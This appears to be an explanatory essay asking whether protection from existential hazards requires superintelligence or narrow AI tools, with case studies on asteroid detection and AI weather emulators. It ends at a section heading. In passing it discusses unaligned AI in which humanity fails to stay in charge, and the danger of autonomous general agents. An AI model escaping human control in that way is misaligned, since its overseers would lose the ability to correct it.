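# Does protection from existential hazards require general superintelligence, or would narrow defensive AI be enough?

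## The question and its terms

An existential hazard is something that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Large asteroids, engineered pandemics and nuclear war are familiar candidates, and many researchers add artificial intelligence (AI) itself. Some plans for protection need only specialised AI software, such as a program that finds asteroid streaks in telescope images. Others depend on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The dispute is over whether humanity needs superintelligence to survive, or whether competent people using specialised software would be enough.

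In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably did what people want, could advise on world-scale decisions, help coordinate efforts to avoid war, and "counter new bioweapons or other emerging dangers". He adds that a world without superintelligence stays exposed to a background of existential risk that "looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies emerge. In his model of timing, this background risk is one of the factors he weighs against the risks of AI.

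Even if superintelligence could stop a bioweapon, something weaker might also be enough, so the claim that only superintelligence could do it needs a separate argument. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a more modest claim. It says that safe and robust AI could automate many of the measures that prevent other catastrophes, but doesn't specify how general that AI must be. It also warns that AI could conceivably cause extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning, so being narrow does not by itself make an AI safe.

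In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to block the most general and autonomous AI systems and developers to build powerful, controllable tools. His claim most relevant to existential hazards, in the chapter *Engineering the future*, is that such tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". He reasons that the world already has nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists, and that better instruments would speed up their work without anyone having to replace them. He concedes that cures for disease would take longer to arrive, but he thinks waiting is the better choice because nearly everyone could still benefit later.

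Bostrom's obvious reply is that 170,000 people die every day, and a postponed benefit does not help them. For existential hazards, the harm from waiting is instead the chance of catastrophe that builds up while the tools are inadequate. Aguirre's "almost" also matters, because most of his examples come from medicine and science, and the small remainder that tools cannot deliver might include defence against a hazard that would kill everyone.

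### Generality and autonomy

Aguirre sorts AI systems by three properties. A system has strong *autonomy* when it can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions with real effects, without significant human oversight. It has strong *generality* when it has a wide scope, performs tasks it was not specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence, or *capability*, when it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

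Four systems show that an AI can be strong in one of these properties and weak in another. Aguirre himself rates GPT-4 on all three, AlphaFold on generality and capability, and driverless cars on autonomy and generality. The other ratings are based on his definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Driverless car | High | Low | High where it matches a skilled driver |
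| Chatbot (GPT-4) | Low | High | Below expert level |
| Autonomous research agent | High | High | High if its work matches that of expert researchers |

AlphaFold, from the company DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. Toby Ord recounts in *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk on existential risk, that biologists had worked out about 50,000 structures before AlphaFold, and that its developers have since published 200 million. Training it took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. AlphaFold excels at one job but does not act on the result. A driverless car also has one job, but it acts without a person approving each turn. GPT-4 could discuss both proteins and traffic law, but it left any action to the user. Its successors are more capable, and Aguirre already counted one of them, OpenAI's o3, as strong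 in intelligence. A research agent takes a question, plans the work, runs the computations and decides what to try next. It comes closest to combining intelligence, generality and autonomy, which Aguirre regards as the danger zone.

Whether a system is narrow or general is a separate question from whether it is a tool or an agent. Generality is the range of things a system can do, and an agent is a system that acts on its own. A bidding bot in an online auction is a narrow agent, and a chatbot that only answers questions is a general tool. The distinction matters for defence because a task may require one property without the other. Reacting within milliseconds requires autonomy but perhaps very little breadth, while making sense of a strange report in an unfamiliar field requires breadth but can leave every decision to a person. Ord suggests that because language models are not inherently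 agents, governments might outlaw advanced agents and still benefit from advanced systems that do not act.

The usual labels describe different combinations of these properties. Narrow AI is built or trained for one task or domain. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, handles many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Aguirre sets a higher standard for "full" AGI, which must match or exceed the top human expert in essentially everything without help, and notes that no human meets it. Bostrom declines to define either AGI or superintelligence precisely. Writers who disagree about whether some defence "needs AGI" may mean different things by the term.

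Tool AI is AI that people keep under their direction by leaving out at least one of high autonomy, high generality and high capability. Aguirre also argues that people should make the important decisions, and that wherever a system acts alone, its builders should supply a guarantee consisting of a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. He accepts that tools can be dangerous, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

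Aguirre concedes two complications to this scheme in his notes. First, the properties reinforce one another, so it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be turned into an agent. Second, some tasks that seem narrow require broad knowledge. Fairly small systems can drive fairly well, but driving reliably enough to be safe turns out to require extensive knowledge of how the world works. A defence against an existential hazard might likewise seem to need only a specialised system, but require broader knowledge when something unusual happens. Aguirre also suggests an intermediate design, in which half of a computing budget goes to general training and half to training on a narrower range of tasks. This should give the system superhuman skill in that range and near-human general understanding.

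### What to compare with what

Narrow AI does not defend anyone by itself. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure, but turning that structure into a drug takes a biologist, a laboratory and eventually a factory. The fair comparison is therefore between a superintelligent general agent and people using narrow tools, rather than the tools alone, because people supply the generality that the tools lack. People can also connect several tools into a larger system whose parts they understand, an idea that the researcher Eric Drexler developed as Comprehensive AI Services.

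Put this way, the case for narrow tools looks much better, but it has to hold even though the people using them are slow and quarrel. Ord had expected a clear and present danger to unite humanity, but he concluded from Covid that the unity lasts a few months before old political divisions return. He had also held the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control in high regard, and thought that neither lived up to it during the pandemic.

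The general agent should be assessed just as realistically. It would need factories, laboratories and launch sites, and either permission to use them or the power to use them without it. Its owners would face the same rival governments and sceptical public. A third option, and the one most likely to be available in practice, is a team of people who use narrow tools together with a general-purpose model that advises them but does not act. If such a team can provide the protection, the hazard is no reason to build an autonomous superintelligence, even if the narrow tools alone would have failed.

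### How large the hazards are

The most widely used figures come from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, counting both extinction and any collapse or dystopia from which humanity could never recover. Aird (2020) collected these figures and other writers' estimates in a public database.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
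|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All hazards together | 1 in 6 |

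"Other human-made risks" includes nanotechnology and lasting dystopias. The rows add up to about 19%, a little more than the total, because Ord rounds heavily and because humanity can lose its future only once.

AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks make up nearly nine-tenths of that sum. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics about 33,000 times higher than the risk from asteroids, so even a perfect asteroid defence, with or without AI, would barely change his total.

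Ord reached the table's figure for AI by multiplying a roughly 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a roughly 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future. The proposed means of protection is thus also the largest single hazard in the table. He reached the nuclear figure similarly, from a 5% chance of full-scale war and a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential, but this figure understates the risk from war because war also makes other disasters more likely. Ord guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. That supports Bostrom's case, which counts avoiding war among the main benefits of a superintelligence.

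Ord acknowledges that these figures are his own judgements and warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls even that surprisingly precise for such a subject. It also says it is unclear whether "unaligned AI" covers only systems that seize control or also systems that obey a malicious owner.

The evidence behind the rows is very uneven. Natural hazards have a long record. A species with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has lasted, so our yearly risk from natural hazards is almost certainly lower. For asteroids, an apparently independent estimate in Aird's database, by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, is 0.00013%, close to Ord's 0.0001%. Engineered pathogens have no such record, and estimates of their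 risk differ widely. In a reply to Ord, James Fodor put the chance of extinction from them at 0.0002%, while Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe, a somewhat broader category, at about 3%. If Fodor is right, engineered pandemics are barely worse than asteroids. The median answer at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk was 2%, much nearer to Ord's, though Aird cautions that many of these estimators had read one another's work.

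Later work has not settled the matter. In his 2024 talk, Ord gave no new numbers but judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the news on pandemics and AI was mixed. A 2022 forecasting tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. However, its results cannot be used to check Ord's most contested estimate. Vasco Grilo points out in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the main round did not ask about extinction from pathogens, natural or engineered, because the tournament's funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

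Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary enormously. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that one safety researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Forecasters agree more about smaller harms. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Such an event would fall far short of extinction, and the disagreement is about how likely AI harm is to grow from that scale to extinction.

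*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not base policy on forecasts of this kind. It is right to warn against reading "1 in 10" as a measurement, and the warning applies equally to the figures for engineered pandemics and unforeseen hazards. But choosing between narrow and general defences requires only a rough idea of where most of the danger lies, and most of the estimators place it with human-made technologies. The asteroid figure is the firmest in the table but also among the smallest, so showing that narrow AI could protect us from asteroids would do very little to show that it is enough.

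### Four questions for each defence

Claims about what "AI" can do against "existential risk" are too loose to test. They become testable for a particular hazard, with four questions:

1. What has to be done to prevent the catastrophe, or to survive it?
2. What does that job today, whether software, people or institutions?
3. How does the present arrangement fail?
4. Would a more general or more autonomous AI repair that failure?

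The fourth question decides the dispute, and the answer depends on the kind of failure. If a system misses a threat because it resembles nothing in the training data, greater generality might well help. If the response comes too late because a person had to approve it, the system needs more autonomy, but possibly no more generality. Other failures have nothing to do with intelligence. Ord thinks that if China had been using metagenomic sequencing in 2019, a method that reads all the genetic material in a sample, doctors would have known that they were facing a new relative of the SARS virus. They lacked a machine in the right laboratory and a habit of sending samples to it, both of which people had already recommended.

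## Finding and tracking asteroids and comets

To defend the Earth against asteroids and comets, astronomers first search for near-Earth objects, the ones whose orbits bring them within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. They then predict where each will be for the next century. If one is going to hit the Earth, somebody has to push it off course.

The search begins with an image of a patch of sky. Software subtracts an older image of the same patch, which removes the stars and galaxies and leaves whatever has moved or changed in brightness. A slow or distant asteroid leaves a dot in the difference image, and one passing close to the Earth leaves a streak. Other programs link the dots or streaks from several exposures into an orbit. The measurements go to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which processes more than 50 million observations a year from 2,600 observatories, according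 to *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025). Monitoring centres, including those of NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), then project each orbit forward and compute the chance of an impact.

### Picking out the streaks

People still do part of this work by eye. Software for the Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), a survey camera on Palomar Mountain in California, picks out anything roughly linear in the camera's difference images. More than 99.9% of these candidates are false, mostly badly subtracted stars, cosmic rays and satellite trails. A line-fitting program discards about a tenth of the false ones, and a neural-network classifier called DeepStreaks typically removes at least 90% of the rest. Human scanners then check the remaining streaks, up to a few thousand a night, and find about ten asteroids, some of them already catalogued.

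In *Deep Learning to Improve the Discovery of Near-Earth Asteroids*, Irureta-Goyena, Helou and colleagues (2025) tried to replace much of this chain with a convolutional neural network, which learns visual patterns from labelled images. The network marks the pixels that probably belong to a streak, and a second program fits the streak's endpoints. The team had only 450 training images of real asteroid streaks, so they also inserted about 20,000 synthetic streaks into real survey images, blurring each to match its exposure. They trained one version of the network on real streaks, one on synthetic streaks and one on a mixture.

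They then tested all three versions on 115 images of real asteroids that they had kept out of training. On average, the network found 84.3% of the asteroids (completeness), and 82.0% of its detections were correct (precision). The three versions scored almost the same, so synthetic streaks were realistic enough to make up for a shortage of real ones.

A second test compared the network with ZTF's human scanners, who had flagged 317 streaks in a set of images from June 2024. The version trained on the mixture found 80% of them and 697 more that a member of the ZTF team confirmed as valid, with only 14 false alarms. More than 80% of the streaks in this test appeared to be artificial satellites, which look the same as asteroids until somebody works out an orbit, so the extra streaks don't mean that the scanners had been missing most of the asteroids. Irureta-Goyena and colleagues also suspect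 that DeepStreaks had thrown out many of the extra streaks before anyone could look at them. The network appears able to take over a tedious inspection job, but the test doesn't show how many new asteroids it would find.

The network also often missed the brightest streaks or split them in two, probably because its training sets contained so few of them. This is a small example of out-of-distribution failure, in which a model performs poorly on inputs unlike its training data. A more general AI might have handled the bright streaks, but adding more of them to the training set would be a much easier fix.

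Moving to another telescope causes similar problems. In *Machine Learning Assisted NEO Discovery and Polarimetric Characterisation with Astronomical Surveys*, Verdoes Kleijn, Grobler and colleagues (2025) report that the same type of network found 65% of the confirmed near-Earth objects in images from OmegaCAM, a camera in Chile, and that only 44% of its detections were real. Classifiers that separate real from false alerts do better, with accuracy above 99%, but *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy* (2025) notes that researchers usually spend considerable time building a new training set for each survey. This extra work is a drawback of narrow AI, though astronomers don't often start new surveys.

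### How Rubin Observatory links its detections

The largest recent batch of discoveries came from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. In April 2026 the University of Washington, whose astronomers wrote the software, announced more than 11,000 new asteroids from about six weeks of early observations. Thirty-three were near-Earth objects, none of which threatens Earth. The team expects to find about 11,000 asteroids every two or three nights in the early years of Rubin's ten-year survey.

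The hard part is deciding which dots on different nights are the same asteroid, because a telescope measures an object's direction but not its distance. Rubin's linking program, heliolinx, gets round this by guessing. *Finding Asteroids Down the Back of the Couch* (2018), which introduced the underlying method, explains that an asteroid's distance from the Earth can change rapidly while its distance from the Sun changes slowly, so the second is the better one to guess. If the Earth is at position E relative to the Sun, and the asteroid lies in direction u at an unknown distance d, then

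|E + d·u| = r

where r is the asteroid's distance from the Sun. Once the program assumes a value for r, it can solve for d.

The program first joins detections from a single night into a short track, or "tracklet". It then assumes a distance from the Sun and a speed towards or away from it, which turns each tracklet into a position and velocity in three dimensions. Next, it moves every tracklet along its implied orbit to a common date. Tracklets from the same asteroid land close together if the guess is right and scatter if it is wrong. The program collects the clusters, fits an orbit to each and discards those that don't fit. According to *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026), astronomers ran every tracklet through 324 combinations of distance and speed for Rubin's first data release, and accepted a candidate only if it had tracklets on at least three nights.

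Clustering makes the search practical. Testing every possible trio among a million tracklets would take on the order of 10^18 comparisons, while sorting them by position takes about 20 million steps for each guess. *The LSST Science Pipelines Software* (2026) gives a design target of finding 95% of the objects whose tracklets Rubin records on three nights within a 15-night window.

All of this linking uses geometry, sorting and curve fitting rather than machine learning. Rubin separately uses a small neural network to score how likely each detection is to be a real object in the sky. The network was about 98% accurate in testing, but its developers warn that this figure does not apply to comets, because they trained it on artificial point-like sources.

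No single linker suits every search. The team behind the first data release did not look for objects within 1.5 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, because anything near the Earth would soon have left the camera's field of view. ATLAS, a telescope network that watches for asteroids approaching the Earth, uses a different program, which tests whether detections fit one accelerating path. *Linking Sky-plane Observations of Moving Objects* (2023) describes Rubin's type of linker as less than ideal for finding such asteroids.

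Software can also miss objects that a telescope has already recorded. In early Rubin data, *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) identified four near-Earth objects that observers first reported 11 to 16 days after Rubin had recorded them. A classifier running on Rubin's leftover detections would have flagged them up to two weeks earlier. Better AI would help here, but it would be another narrow classifier.

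### What limited the answer on 2024 YR4

An ATLAS telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres across, on 27 December 2024. Monitoring centres soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated chance of impact rose to 3.1% in February 2025, the highest ever computed for an asteroid larger than 30 metres, and then fell to practically zero within days.

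The rise was a normal result of better measurements. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 800,000 kilometres long, with every point equally likely, and that the Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, sits on that line. The chance of impact is 1.6%. New observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to 3.2%, although the asteroid's path has not changed. Once further observations shorten the line enough to exclude the Earth, the chance drops to zero. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* describes this rise and sudden fall as a well-understood pattern.

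Shortening the line required larger and larger telescopes because the asteroid was moving away and getting fainter. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) report in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that by the end of January 2025 only telescopes with mirrors of about two metres or more could still contribute. A full Moon then stopped observations for about a week. When they resumed, some of the world's largest telescopes, including the Very Large Telescope in Chile and Keck in Hawaii, supplied most of the measurements that ruled out an impact with Earth. Ground-based telescopes last observed the asteroid on 23 March.

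That left a 4.3% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. According to *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026), such an impact would dig a crater about a kilometre wide and send some debris towards the Earth. Ground telescopes could not observe the asteroid again until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope, which can detect objects roughly 25 times fainter, observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026.

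de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give figures that let a reader check the result. On one axis of a map of the 2032 encounter, the old orbit put the asteroid at −269,000 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 23,000. Hitting the Moon required a value between −260,500 and −257,870. A normal distribution puts about 4.2% of its probability in that interval, which matches the published risk. The new orbit gives −280,610 kilometres with a standard deviation of 720, so the nearest impact point is now 28 standard deviations away. The asteroid should pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre.

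The asteroid's faintness, rather than computation, had delayed this answer. Fitting the orbit was routine, and the awkward part of the analysis was a software problem that people solved. Webb's standard processing removes sudden changes in brightness, on the assumption that they are cosmic rays. Because the telescope was following the asteroid, the background stars drifted across the detector, and the software erased the middles of the stars that astronomers needed as reference points. The astronomers used versions of the images with that step switched off, and three groups measured the asteroid's position independently to check one another. A general-purpose model might well have suggested switching off that step, but the asteroid would still have been too faint to observe sooner.

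Old images can also help astronomers work out an asteroid's orbit. In early 2025 two independent researchers searched old survey images for the asteroid's previous visits. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, describe a series of faint marks in images from 2016 that fit a single orbit, which would miss the Moon's centre by 22,001 kilometres, give or take 49. The marks were too faint to be conclusive by themselves, but Webb's later figure agrees with them to within about one standard deviation.

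Narrow software is making it routine to search archived observations for earlier sightings of a newly found asteroid. *Faster ADAM::Precovery, Built for Rubin* (Kennedy, 2026) describes a program that compared the asteroid 2026 PG with about 11.5 billion archived observations in less than five minutes. It found four possible sightings from a month before the discovery. If they are genuine, they reduce the area of uncertainty around the asteroid's predicted position on the sky by 99%.

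This only works if a telescope happened to record the object earlier. de Wit and colleagues considered a hypothetical 10-metre asteroid on the same orbit as 2024 YR4. It would have become too faint for ground telescopes in early February 2025, while its chance of hitting the Earth was still above 1%. Webb could have followed it into March and ruled out the impact. Without Webb's observations or an earlier image, no amount of intelligence could have determined whether the asteroid would hit.

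### What remains to be found

NASA has counted 874 near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, about 95% of the estimated total, and estimates that about 50 remain undiscovered. It has counted 11,373 wider than 140 metres, which is large enough to level a city. That is roughly 45% of the estimated total, with about 14,000 still to be found. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres across, and astronomers already know the objects of that size well. Without superintelligence, they have therefore nearly finished the part of the census that matters most for human survival.

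Rubin should add nearly 90,000 near-Earth objects of all sizes to the 40,000 that astronomers had found by November 2025. NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope now under construction, will look for asteroids' heat, so it can find dark ones that reflect little sunlight. It will work 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth and see closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* gives the mission's goal as finding two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids above 140 metres in its first five years. The mission's leader, Amy Mainzer, told Congress in 2025 that it would bring the total to 90% within 10 to 12 years. NASA expects that reaching 90% without it would take at least 30 years.

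Congress had asked for that 90% by 2020. In 2022 NASA proposed cutting the mission's budget and moved the launch from 2026 to 2028. By May 2025 the project was ahead of its new schedule and aiming for late 2027, but that month the White House proposed a 47% cut to NASA's science budget. The NASA inspector general's *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* gives a 2028 launch date. It also reports that the planetary defence office had one full-time federal employee, that NASA projects a sharp drop in planetary defence funding after fiscal year 2027, and that the agency has planned no later discovery or deflection missions. Better detection software would not make the telescope launch sooner.

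### Deflection and late warnings

In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, at some 14,000 miles an hour. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour, which showed that people can move an asteroid. It changed the asteroid's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres a second, so the method depends on time. A push along the direction of travel changes how long an asteroid takes to circle the Sun, and it reaches the crossing point earlier or later on every lap. For a nearly circular orbit, the displacement after time t is about

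3 × Δv × t

where Δv is the change in speed. At 2.7 millimetres a second, moving an asteroid by one Earth radius takes about 25 years. A kilometre-wide asteroid has roughly 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, and the same spacecraft would shift it by less than a kilometre a year. Something that large would need many impactors or a nuclear explosion. For now, The Washington Times (2026) reports, space officials say that humanity has no way to deflect even the city-destroying asteroids it hasn't yet found.

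Long-period comets are harder still, because a census of near-Earth objects cannot list them in advance. They fall in from far beyond the planets on orbits lasting centuries or more. A comet first seen near Saturn's orbit, ten times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, reaches the Earth's distance in about two and a half years. Astronomers discovered Comet Siding Spring in January 2013, less than two years before it passed close to Mars in October 2014. Even if a spacecraft could reach a comet on the day of its discovery, moving the comet by one Earth radius in two and a half years would require changing its velocity by about 8 centimetres a second, some 30 times the change that DART achieved on a much smaller body.

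The best case for a far more capable AI in planetary defence is an object discovered late, because the AI might design an interceptor in weeks when engineers would need years. People would still have to build, test and launch the interceptor, and governments can avoid the rush by building one beforehand. Larger telescopes would also give earlier warning. Giving the AI more autonomy would add little, because even a late discovery leaves people months to decide what to do.

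### The deflection dilemma

A standing interceptor creates a danger of its own. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that any technology able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Many more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, so a reckless government would have more chances to misuse the technology than a responsible one would have to use it properly. Ord estimates the natural risk at one in a million per century. If that is about right, even a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic misuse would make the interceptor more dangerous than the asteroids and comets.

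The risk of misuse depends on the deflector. An attacker using a spacecraft like DART would need an asteroid that was already going to pass very close to Earth, and would then have to wait decades while observatories around the world watched its orbit change. Any state able to attempt this could do terrible harm sooner with ordinary nuclear weapons. The risk is much greater with the powerful nuclear devices that might stop a large comet at short notice, because they could redirect many more objects, and faster. Putting an autonomous AI in charge of these devices would not remove the danger, since its owners could misuse it and it could go wrong.

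Sagan and Ostro preferred to survey the sky first and put off building deflectors until someone found a real threat. That is reasonable for asteroids, because a good survey should give decades of warning, but it could leave only two years to build a deflector for a long-period comet.

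## Weather and climate emulators

Extreme weather is unlikely to end humanity. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) puts the death toll from tropical cyclones over the past 50 years at more than 700,000, which is far short of extinction, and Ord estimates the existential risk from climate change as a whole at only 1 in 1,000. Weather forecasting is still a good test for narrow AI, because narrow AI already outperforms older methods on most measures and researchers have tested how it handles events unlike anything in its training data.

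### Two ways to forecast the weather

A forecast starts from an analysis, which is an estimate of the atmosphere's current state on a three-dimensional grid. A physics-based model then applies equations for motion, heat and moisture to each grid cell to calculate the state a short time later, and repeats the process. It uses approximate formulas for processes smaller than a cell, such as individual clouds. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that improvements to this method and its data have added about a day of useful warning per decade.

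An emulator is a neural network that learns the step from one state to the next out of past analyses, without using the equations. FourCastNet, an early example, computes

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

where x is the state of the atmosphere, M is the network and θ is its adjustable parameters. In training, the network receives an old analysis and predicts the next one. Software measures the error and adjusts θ to reduce it, over decades of archived weather. To forecast ten days ahead, the trained network takes 40 steps, using each output as the next input. It runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based model.

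This procedure does not force the network to obey physical laws. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards roughly balances the effects of the Earth's rotation and the wind's curved path. In FourCastNet's cyclones, that balance fails within about 200 kilometres of the centre. Emulators still depend on physics-based models to produce the archive they learn from and the analysis that starts each forecast.

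The way developers score errors also affects how well an emulator forecasts extremes. Suppose tomorrow's peak wind is equally likely to be 20 or 40 metres a second. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by forecasting 30, a value that will not occur. Emulators trained this way, which give a single "deterministic" forecast, therefore tend to smooth out extremes. Newer, probabilistic emulators produce a set of different forecasts, called an ensemble. In this example, about half of them should show 20 and half 40.

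### What emulators do better

Emulators have mostly outperformed physics-based models on standard measures. Messori and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 targets, such as temperature at one altitude five days ahead. GenCast, a probabilistic successor, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets.

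ECMWF has its own emulator, AIFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports significant improvements over the centre's physics-based model on its main scores. In January 2025, AIFS forecast record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast ten days ahead, earlier than the physics-based model did. In tests that Messori and colleagues review, AIFS forecast extreme temperatures and winds better than the physics-based model in many places, but it had larger errors at many points on land, especially in longer-range forecasts.

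Emulators have been good at predicting where a tropical cyclone will go but bad at predicting how strong it will get. Large-scale winds steer the storm, and a coarse grid captures those well. But emulators learn from analyses with grid cells about 28 kilometres wide, which blur the strongest winds because those blow in a small area around the storm's centre.

Google DeepMind reduced this weakness in WeatherNext Cyclones by training it jointly on global analyses (20 terabytes) and an expert-curated database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones (about 10 megabytes). In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised US hurricane model, a gain that Alet and colleagues equate with a decade of earlier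 progress.

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using WeatherNext Cyclones in 2025, alongside physics-based models. Adding it to the centre's usual blend of models improved track forecasts by an average of 28% and intensity forecasts by 6%. At longer lead times, the blend of older models still predicted intensity better than WeatherNext Cyclones alone.

Alet and colleagues tested their own product, but outside researchers found a similar pattern in a related DeepMind model without the special cyclone training. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared this model with ECMWF's ensemble on 41 storms from 2025. The DeepMind model's track forecasts were better for about 90% of the storms, but it still underestimated peak winds.

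### Removing the strongest storms

The worst storms are so rare that an AI weather model could fail on them completely and still have a good average score. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record.

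The researchers prepared five versions of the training archive for 1979 to 2015. The first was complete. The second left out every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly meant leaving out all cyclones of Category 3 and above. This removed a quarter of the data, so for comparison the third version was cut to the same size but kept all the strong storms. Of the last two, one left out strong storms only in the western Pacific and the other only in the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five networks on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

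The networks trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them. As a storm's pressure approached 988 hectopascals, their forecast pressures began to lag behind the real ones and barely fell below 980, while the real storms dropped below 970. If a forecast began when the storm was already strong, they predicted that it would weaken. None of their 255 forecasts for Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day in 2023, showed the danger. The networks trained on the equally small archive that included strong storms did about as well as those trained on everything, so the failure was not caused by having less data.

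The impaired networks performed as well as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones, so a forecaster would have seen no sign of a problem in the usual scores.

The networks did much better when the training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean. They correctly forecast that Category 5 cyclones there would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 storms tested in the western Pacific, they matched the networks trained on all the data. All the archives also contained winter storms outside the tropics with pressures just as low, but these did not help the networks. Such storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts instead of warm seas.

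### Dubai's rain

A storm over Dubai in April 2024 was a natural version of the same test. It dropped 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 kilometres wide, when the most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the emulators had extrapolated from Dubai's weaker storms or learned from heavier storms of the same type elsewhere, which the team calls translocation.

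To find out, the team briefly retrained GraphCast on data in which similar storms outside Dubai never dropped more than 30 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, leaving Dubai's own records unchanged. The retrained emulator still predicted the right winds and pressures, but its rainfall forecast fell to slightly above 30 millimetres. GraphCast had evidently relied on storms in other places to forecast the heavier rain.

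GraphCast's forecasts of the heaviest rain anywhere were much worse. For five storms that each brought at least 90 millimetres in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked between 30 and 60 millimetres, although its training data included a storm with 126 millimetres. Some of that error comes from smoothing, which developers can reduce by changing how they train the network. Smoothing does not explain the cyclone result, because networks with the same design did well once they were trained on strong storms.

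### Do physics-based models still win on records?

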